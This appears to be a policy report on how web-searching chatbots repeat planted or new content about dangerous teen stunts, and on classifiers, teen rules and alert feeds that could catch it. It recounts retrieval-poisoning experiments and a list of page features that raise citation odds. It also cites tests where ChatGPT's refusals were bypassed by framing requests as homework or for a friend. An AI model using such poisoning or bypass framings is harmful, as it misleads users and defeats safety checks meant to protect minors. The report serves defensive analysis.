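Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, measured how easily one page can fill a data void. They created 56 voids, including breaking news and newly coined terms, and published a single page for each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about these topics, wording some questions to sound excited, some sceptical and some neutral.

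The planted page showed up in 31% of the answers, usually as a cited source. Pages on established sites, or on new sites that the team had submitted to search engines, appeared in 42.3%. If the team ran similar numbers of tests at each level of visibility, the rate for unsubmitted new sites must have been about 8%. Most forum posts about a stunt are on large, well-indexed sites, so 42.3% is probably the better estimate for them.

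Only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited a planted page warned about it, so about 22% of all answers passed on the planted material without a warning. Sceptical questions, such as a worried parent asking "is this really true?", would have been only slightly safer than an excited teenager's.

Guerra and colleagues also found five features that made assistants more likely to retrieve and cite a page: correct technical terms, a summary at the top, statistics, references to sources and safety guidance. Poison centres could easily use this list, but so could anyone who wanted to make a harmful page look responsible.

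These were deliberate attacks. Teenagers who post a stunt aren't usually trying to manipulate a search engine, but their page can still rank highly if it is one of the only ones that use the challenge's name.

Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, tried something similar with a page on a personal website that ranked technology journalists by how well they ate hot dogs, with Germain in first place. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain recalls that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* adds that the topic was easy to dominate because Google's data showed practically no searches for it.

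A rival journalist then published a competing page and failed to take the title. Germain thinks the original claim had an advantage because a BBC article had repeated it while explaining that it was false. If Germain is right, coverage that debunks a hoax can make the hoax rank higher. News stories about a challenge that nobody is doing could have the same effect.

A false medical claim took longer to spread, or at least for anyone to notice. A team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Sweden, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and put two blog posts and two fake papers about it online in early 2024. By April, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were all describing the condition as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The delay was at most about four months and could have been much shorter.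 Some answers may have come from training rather than search, but models released that spring would have needed unusually recent training data.

At least one of the papers contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up", and the stated funding came from Lord of the Rings. The assistants repeated the claim anyway, sometimes to users who hadn't typed the name and had only asked about discoloured eyelids and blue light. A false page about a stunt could similarly affect answers to someone who describes an injury without mentioning any challenge.

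### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The regular tests of AI search mostly use false news stories. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Between those tests, developers had given chatbots access to the web and made them decline fewer questions, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). A chatbot that refuses to answer can't repeat a false claim, so part of the rise may be due to chatbots answering more questions.

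By January 2026 the rate was a little over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on only ten false claims, so the apparent improvement could partly reflect its choice of claims.

In a July 2026 test, reported in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with search engines on 15 recent false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than pages of ordinary search results did. The summaries above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary results. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most.

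Google objected that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. The objection is fair for the average user, but questions about a new stunt are also rare.

NPR also describes a working paper that found AI tools make more mistakes when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Fact-checkers had already examined all 15 stories in NPR's test. A week-old challenge would usually have no fact-check yet, so chatbots might do worse on it than these results suggest.

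Evidence on health is more limited. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* cites a 2026 report by ECRI, an organisation that studies patient safety, that describes chatbots suggesting wrong diagnoses and inventing body parts. These examples don't show how often such errors occur. None of these tests included a question about a dangerous challenge.

### Four controls and their costs

An operator can change what the index contains, how results rank and which text reaches the model. The table applies four such controls to two of the cases above and to a week-old stunt with no official page. The entries are inferences from how each control works.

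| Control | Penny stunt | Hot-dog claim | Week-old stunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank trusted sites higher | Perhaps, if a better page was available | No, there was nothing to rank above it | No, for the same reason |
| Hold back new pages for two days | No, the page was nearly two years old | Yes, for two days | No |
| Screen each passage for danger | Probably | No, the claim is harmless | Probably, if the passage gives instructions |
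| Keep warnings with the text | Partly, the girl would have heard the warning | No, the page had none | Only if the page has a warning |

Search engines already rely on ranking more than any other control. Google gives extra weight to signs of expertise and trustworthiness for health and crisis topics. This lowers the ranking of local reporters and forum users, who are often the first to notice a stunt. A stricter version would use only approved sources. Developers who build on Grok, for instance, can restrict a search to 20 chosen accounts on X, which could all belong to poison centres and health agencies. The assistant would then find nothing about a week-old stunt. If the question is about safety, admitting this is better than repeating a stranger's post, as long as the assistant doesn't treat the lack of results as a sign that the stunt is safe.

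Holding back new pages helps little. If official advice appears on day 17, a two-day delay still leaves 15 days when an assistant can find the stunt but no official advice. Covering the whole gap would take a delay of weeks, or months for something like the Benadryl challenge, which would make the assistant useless for news. The delay would also hold back the advice unless the operator exempted trusted sites. Software often can't tell how old a page is, so it may treat an old page at a new address as new.

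Screening each passage is more promising because it checks the text the model will use. The classifier would have received the penny instructions without the surrounding article, and on their own they look dangerous. The main drawbacks are added delay and false alarms. If an assistant retrieves ten passages for a question and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones, about 5% of questions will lose at least one useful passage. In most cases the other nine will be enough. But the classifier is far more likely to wrongly block first-aid advice about an overdose than a recipe.

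An operator could reduce the delay by scoring passages once, when they enter the index, instead of every time somebody asks a question. It would then have to score them all again whenever the classifier changed, which for a large index means billions of passages.

Keeping warnings attached probably takes the fewest resources of the four. The software could add the page's title and the sentences before and after to each passage. If a typical passage is 200 words and the additions total 50, the model processes 25% more text. In the Alexa case, either the title or the next few words would have made it obvious that the article was a warning.

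This works only if the warning is close to the description and in a form the software can read. People also add "do not try this at home" to posts that encourage a stunt, so a warning shouldn't exempt a passage from screening.

The model then has to use the warning properly. In NPR's test, Meta AI presented one false story as something a French magazine had reported, and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't confirm the story. A teenager who asks about a stunt may not read that far. The operator can put the warning before the description in the text it gives the model, and instruct the model to keep that order in its answer. Then, if the reader stops early or a voice assistant cuts the answer short, the reader is more likely to miss the description than the warning.

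## What catches a challenge at answer time, and can health alerts keep those checks current?

An operator can change a written safety rule in days, without retraining a model. In spring 2026, an operator could have used a health alert about Benadryl almost three months before any new model could have been trained on it. But the first alert came nearly four months after the rise in overdoses. OpenAI's rules mention dangerous challenges, but no published score shows how well its checks handle them. No developer appears to have said that it uses health alerts to update its checks.

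### Between the question and the answer

An operator can stop a bad answer about a stunt at several points. An input classifier labels the user's message before the model answers. The model may refuse, because developers train finished models on examples of requests to turn down. An output classifier then checks the draft answer. The operator can make any of these checks stricter based on the user's age.

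OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that check text, images and audio in real time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds "safety context", which combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI tested it on self-harm and violence, but it could also help with stunts when no single question looks alarming. For example, a teenager might ask about an allergy medicine on Monday and about filming a dare on Tuesday.

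The weak points below are inferences from how each check works.

| Check | What it has to go on | Weak point with a new stunt |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The user's message | An unfamiliar name looks harmless |
| Trained refusal | The conversation and any retrieved text | The model may never have met the stunt |
| Output classifier | The draft answer | It may catch the answer only after the user has started reading |
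| Stricter rules for teenagers | The account's stated or estimated age | Some teenagers pass as adults |

The output classifier can detect a challenge most easily, because an answer that explains the stunt has to describe the dangerous act. A question like "How do you do the colander challenge?" contains almost no information about the danger.

Several checks in a row give less protection than they appear to. If three checks each miss 20% of dangerous exchanges, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.8% get past all three. But developers train the checks on much the same old text, so all of them could miss a challenge with a new name. If each missed 80% of exchanges about a new challenge, about half would get through even if the mistakes were unrelated.

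### Which developers have rules about challenges

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "promoting or facilitating dangerous challenges" to minors but don't define "dangerous challenges". OpenAI already listed the ban in October 2025. It applies to everyone who uses OpenAI's services, so a homework app built on one of its models would break the rules if it encouraged students under 18 to try dangerous challenges.

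A separate document, the Model Spec, sets out how the models themselves should behave. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles for users aged 13 to 17, which call for extra care over "dangerous activities and substances". ChatGPT should offer safer alternatives, encourage teenagers to get help offline and, if the danger is immediate, urge them to contact emergency services. Safer alternatives suit challenges well, since the girl who asked Alexa for something to do would probably have accepted another balancing trick.

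OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes how the company estimates whether a user is under 18 from their stated age, the age of the account, the times of day when it is active and how they use it. If the estimate is under 18, ChatGPT reduces exposure to several kinds of content, including viral challenges that could encourage risky behaviour. Users whose age is uncertain also get the safer version, and adults misjudged as under 18 can prove their age with a selfie. In July, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) again listed "risky viral challenges" among the subjects with stronger safeguards.

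OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) mentions dangerous activities but not challenges. The help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, says that ChatGPT for Teens "may reduce" viral challenges that could push risky behaviour.

"Reduce" could mean that ChatGPT refuses to discuss a stunt, explains the danger but leaves out the method, or avoids raising the subject. The difference would matter to a 14-year-old who has just received a dare and wants to know whether it is safe.

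The search settings don't obviously help either. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, which compares the adult and teenage versions, notes that the company's Atlas browser hides explicit links from teenagers by default, but a newspaper page about a stunt is unlikely to count as explicit.

OpenAI's rules are the clearest on dangerous challenges, but other developers may also have rules on them. The published categories for Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, classifiers that anyone can download, don't list challenges by name. Those categories may not match the rules for either company's own chatbot.

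### One score for alcohol, vapes and stunts

OpenAI built the rules for teenagers into GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, during the training that follows the main text-prediction stage. It trained the model not to encourage "age-restricted challenges" when a user is known or predicted to be under 18. The description of the tests uses the plainer term "dangerous challenges / activities".

OpenAI tested Astra in six areas with its protections for teenagers switched on, using some of the hardest examples from real use. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six, and one of the two largest gains was in the area that includes challenges.

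That is encouraging, but the same area covers age-restricted goods and services. If most of its test questions were about buying alcohol or vapes, the score could rise a lot without any change in the answers about stunts. The mixed category in KORA, the child-safety benchmark, has the same problem. Even a separate score for challenges would need to be split between old and new ones, since a model might handle the Benadryl challenge perfectly and fail on one from last week.

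OpenAI also cautions that these scores don't estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because the examples are deliberately difficult.

### Accounts registered as 13-year-olds

Outside testers have looked at teenage accounts, but not at challenges. The best-documented test is in *Fake Friend*, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published in August 2025. Its researchers registered three ChatGPT accounts as 13-year-olds and wrote 20 prompts for each, with one set on self-harm and suicide, one on eating disorders and one on substance abuse.

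They also sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through the API, the connection that lets other software use the model. They labelled 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) harmful.

The test was smaller than its 1,200 responses suggest, because they came from only 60 prompts. Only 36 of those prompts ever produced a harmful response through the API, and they did so in about 89% of their 720 responses. Repeating the prompts therefore added little, and a different set of 60 could have produced a noticeably different rate. The API has no teenage accounts, so the 53% describes the model without any age-based rules.

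In the ChatGPT app, where the accounts did have a registered age, 45 of the 60 prompts (75%) led to harmful answers. When ChatGPT refused, it often answered after the testers said the request was for a friend or a presentation.

None of the 60 prompts was about a challenge, dare, stunt or trend. The closest were general questions about which prescription drugs make people high and what "legal highs" are. An answer to the second could include Benadryl.

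According to Newser's *Watchdog Slams 'Ineffective' ChatGPT Guardrails for Teens*, OpenAI said it was still working on how ChatGPT can "identify and respond appropriately in sensitive situations", and that harmless conversations can drift into sensitive subjects. The company didn't directly address the watchdog's findings.

The group repeated the exercise in *Safety Not Found*, which Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reported on 2 December. This time it used four accounts registered as 13-year-olds, in the UK, Ireland, the United States and Canada. Of 120 initial prompts, 41% got harmful responses. The researchers then disguised the remaining requests, for instance as homework, and the total rose to 82%. By those percentages, the disguises worked on about 49 of the 71 prompts that had first received safe answers, or roughly 69%.

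The tests do not show that ChatGPT improved. Its rate rose from 75% to 82% between the two tests in which researchers could push back, although the second may have used harder prompts or better disguises. The drop from 53% to 41% is a weaker comparison because one test used the API and the other used teenage accounts.

The group counted a response as harmful if it contained enabling information, even if it also carried a warning. That rule is sensible for stunts too, because a warning doesn't remove the instructions.

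The 2026 study covered suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and illegal substances, but again not challenges. Even its drug questions were only loosely relevant to the Benadryl challenge, which was sending teenagers to hospital that year, because Benadryl is legal.

Parents may not be alerted when their teenagers ask about stunts. OpenAI alerts linked parent accounts in certain high-risk situations, and has mentioned self-harm, eating disorders and violence in its announcements. According to Tech Times UK, the Irish parent account received two alerts during the tests, the British one received one, and the American and Canadian accounts received none. All three alerts concerned suicide and self-harm.

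Other chatbots have shown a similar gap in tests. Common Sense Media (2025), a children's advocacy group, assessed how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI handled teenagers' mental health. The chatbots had improved at responding to explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but consistently missed other conditions. A question about a stunt may signal danger even less explicitly, since the person asking usually wants to have fun. The group's earlier research, cited in PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, found that 13- and 14-year-olds were significantly more likely than older teenagers to trust a chatbot's advice.

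A test on challenges could reuse this design with three changes. The prompts would cover old, recent and invented stunts. Half would come from teenagers who want to take part, and half from teenagers who need help or want to know whether a stunt is safe. Testers would count a refusal to answer any prompt in the second half as a failure, which neither of the group's studies did.

### What British law requires

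The UK's Online Safety Act, whose definition of a dangerous stunt appears at the start, treats such content as legal but harmful to children. Platforms where users share content must protect children in at-risk age groups from seeing it. Search services have a slightly weaker duty to minimise the risk that those children come across it.

Parliament wrote these duties for social media and search engines, so a chatbot falls under them only if it resembles one or the other. Ofcom explained this in an open letter to AI developers in November 2024. An assistant that gives live results from several websites is a search service. A site where users share chatbots or AI-generated text with other users counts as a platform. If a teenager posts a chatbot's stunt instructions on TikTok, TikTok has the same duties as if the teenager had written them.

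A chatbot that answers one person from its training alone is neither of these. If two children got the same description of a stunt, one from an assistant that looked it up and the other from a model that learned it in training, the Act as passed in 2023 would clearly cover only the first. That seems hard to justify, because both children face the same danger.

In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. Explaining how to bite a laundry pod is generally legal, so the extension alone would not cover it.

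The duty gives operators of assistants that do search a reason to check retrieved pages as well as the model's own words, but it doesn't specify how to find out about new stunts.

### A classifier that works from a written rule

Most classifiers learn what counts as harmful during training, so changing what they catch means collecting examples and training them again. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that instead reads a developer's written policy along with each text and decides whether the text breaks it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* notes that teams can update the policy quickly because it isn't part of the training.

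In March 2026, OpenAI released six ready-made policies for this classifier, including one on "dangerous activities and challenges" (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*, 2026). The outside organisations Common Sense Media and everyone.ai advised on them. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and says they don't reflect all of its internal rules.

Here is an invented policy with an addition based on the Washington alert. It is much shorter than a real one would be.

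> Flag text that dares, urges or teaches anyone under 18 to do a stunt likely to cause serious injury or poisoning, whatever the stunt is called. Do not flag news, warnings or first aid that leave out the method. Added 28 April: more teenagers are overdosing on diphenhydramine (Benadryl and store brands). Flag answers that give an amount for getting high. Never flag advice to call a poison centre.

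The new paragraph applies from the next message to every model that uses the check, including older models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, whose training data ended before the alert. The same classifier could also screen retrieved passages, and OpenAI suggests using the policies on stored content as well as live conversations.

OpenAI found that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, which leaves gaps in some places and filters too much in others. In the invented policy, for example, "leave out the method" is hard to apply to the Benadryl challenge, because saying that teenagers overdose on Benadryl already reveals most of the method.

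OpenAI's *Teen Safety Policy Pack* supplies test examples with each policy and tells developers to run them before they release a change. This would show whether the new paragraph had broken something that used to work, but not whether it catches the new stunt, because the examples predate the stunt. Somebody would have to write new ones. If the classifier caught all of 20 new examples, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, which is good enough for an emergency fix but not for one that goes unexamined for a year.

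The classifier also writes out its reasoning, which could help a developer see why it flagged a news report. But that reasoning isn't always reliable. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) lists hallucinated chains of thought among the problems it covers.

A longer policy takes more computing power to apply, which limits how much can be added. The added paragraph is 30 words, so fifty like it would make the classifier process 1,500 more words with every message it checks. A general rule should cover most challenges, with additions only for names and acts that the classifier wouldn't otherwise recognise.

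### How much time would an alert have saved?

Suppose a developer needs three working days to write, test and deploy a rule. The table compares this with the wait for the first model that could have trained on each 2026 alert.

| | Washington alert | National advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 23 April | 12 June |
| New rule in use | 28 April | 17 June |
| First model that could have trained on it | 24 July | 1 September |
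| Time saved | 87 days | 76 days |

The comparison reflects the best case for retraining, since a model that could have trained on an alert may have learned nothing from it. Rebuilding a corpus also doesn't change models already in use.

But the developer would still have been late. If the rise began at the start of January, Washington's alert came 112 days into it, and the new rule would have followed on day 117. Even an instant update would have saved only the last five days. Updating faster can therefore help only a little, because the developer has nothing to work from before the alert.

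Laundry pods are a better example of why fast updates matter. The first alert came on 16 January 2018. A rule could have been in use by the 19th, in the same week that poison centres recorded 47 more cases, while a retrained model would not have been ready until spring.

The Benadryl alerts would also have added little to the blocking itself, because a sensible policy would have covered that challenge since 2020. The news in them would have been more useful to the model that writes the answers than to the classifier. A parent who asked in May whether the Benadryl challenge was still going on should have heard that overdoses were rising in Washington State. An operator could add a short note about this to the model's instructions for each relevant question, or make sure that searches find the alert.

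### What should a feed contain?

A feed here means a regular stream of alerts from poison centres to developers, in a form software can use. The simplest version would forward public alerts, so its warnings would come as late as those alerts do.

A faster alert system could pass on suspicions before the centres publish them. The raw automatic alarms would be useless for this, because by the 2013 count staff had confirmed fewer than 1% of them as significant, so a toxicologist would have to choose which suspicions to send. The standard of proof could be lower than for a public warning, which is harder to withdraw if it's mistaken and may advertise the stunt. If a centre privately told developers about odd cases involving a household product, they could tighten the rule for two weeks and undo the change if the suspicion came to nothing.

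A recipe like NyQuil chicken is dangerous even if hardly anyone cooks it, so each entry should record the hazard separately from the evidence that people are doing it. A status such as "cases confirmed", "reported but unconfirmed" or "no known cases" can summarize that evidence. For Blue Whale, a hoax with no confirmed deaths, the entry should help the model explain the hoax without causing new alarm.

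A developer who searched alerts for challenge names would have missed Washington's, which didn't mention a challenge. The invented rule avoids this by describing the drug and the behaviour. But a classifier also needs to know the current name if teenagers use it without describing the act. The feed could include names for the classifier, and the operator could instruct the model not to mention one unless the user does, so that a teenager who asks about hay fever tablets isn't told about a challenge involving them.

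I worry most about blocking safety advice. Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions about teenagers and Benadryl. People who want to try the challenge ask 100 of them, and parents, pupils writing essays and people in an emergency ask the other 900. A rule that blocks 80% of the first group and 5% of the second stops 80 dangerous exchanges and 45 legitimate ones, possibly including one with a 14-year-old whose friend has swallowed the pills and won't wake up.

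Stricter rules for teenagers make this more likely, because the friend asking for help also has a teenage account. Checking the answer instead of the question would avoid much of the problem. The software could then allow "Call a poison centre now" and block an amount for getting high, without needing to know who asked. If it still blocks an answer about an overdose, it should show emergency numbers rather than just refusing.

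OpenAI reports that Astra refuses harmless requests less often than earlier models. That result covers requests in general, though, so the test would need repeating on teenage accounts and questions about overdoses.

### Could social media give an earlier warning?

Posts about a stunt appear before anyone calls a poison centre, so they could in principle lead to earlier health alerts. The closest published attempt to use posts this way concerns vaping. In *Content and trend analysis of user-generated nicotine sickness tweets*, Purushothaman, McMann and colleagues (2022) collected 5,651 tweets from 2018 to 2020 containing "nic sick" or similar terms, which young people use for feeling ill after too much nicotine.

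Two researchers sorted the tweets by hand and found that 1,034, or 18%, described somebody's symptoms. The rest included explanations of the term and unrelated posts. So even an unusually specific search phrase had a precision of only 18%, and "Benadryl" alone would surely do much worse.

Calls and tweets rose together at first. Relevant tweets had their largest monthly jump, 63%, in September 2019, the same month poison centres recorded the most e-cigarette and liquid nicotine cases, at 871. The tweets therefore gave no visible early warning, although monthly totals would hide a lead of a week or two.

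In 2020, poison centre cases and tweets diverged. Cases stayed between 270 and 371 a month, while tweets kept rising and peaked in December. Purushothaman and colleagues suspect that people with mild symptoms post about them instead of calling, and add that the pandemic may have reduced calls. Both explanations are plausible. But a developer watching the tweets that autumn would have seen a growing problem that didn't appear in the official figures, and couldn't have told which source was right.

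The numbers were also small. The busiest month had 94 relevant tweets, about three a day, and only eight tweets in three years described deliberate overuse, the behaviour closest to a challenge. The paper's statistical test adds little to these counts because it failed to show that monthly volume was stable, which does not mean that volume rose.

This study used old posts, and the team already knew which phrase to look for. The team chose 2018 to 2020 because Google searches for "nic sick" were rising then. A live system would have neither the phrase nor the dates, so it would have to detect an unfamiliar phrase, identify its meaning and classify it as dangerous. Sorting the tweets would be manageable, since an average month had about 157 and a person spending ten seconds on each would finish in under half an hour.

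Users' questions may be a better source for chatbot operators. If hundreds of teenage accounts asked about a challenge that no one had mentioned the week before, the operator would know almost at once, perhaps before any poison centre. It could count new phrases without anyone reading individual conversations, though parents and regulators would reasonably want to know how. A jump in questions would show only that people were curious, as with the searches for NyQuil chicken, so somebody would still have to check whether the stunt was real.

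User reports are a weaker source, at least in one test. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes the group's attempt to report harmful content through the company's own system. A warning about a new stunt could easily go unanswered there too.

No developer is publicly known to use a feed from poison centres or social media monitoring to update its checks for challenges. The closest arrangements OpenAI has announced are a network of physicians it consults for its safety research and a council of experts on well-being. A member of either group could pass on an alert, but OpenAI hasn't described any regular process for using poison centre alerts to update the rule its classifiers apply.
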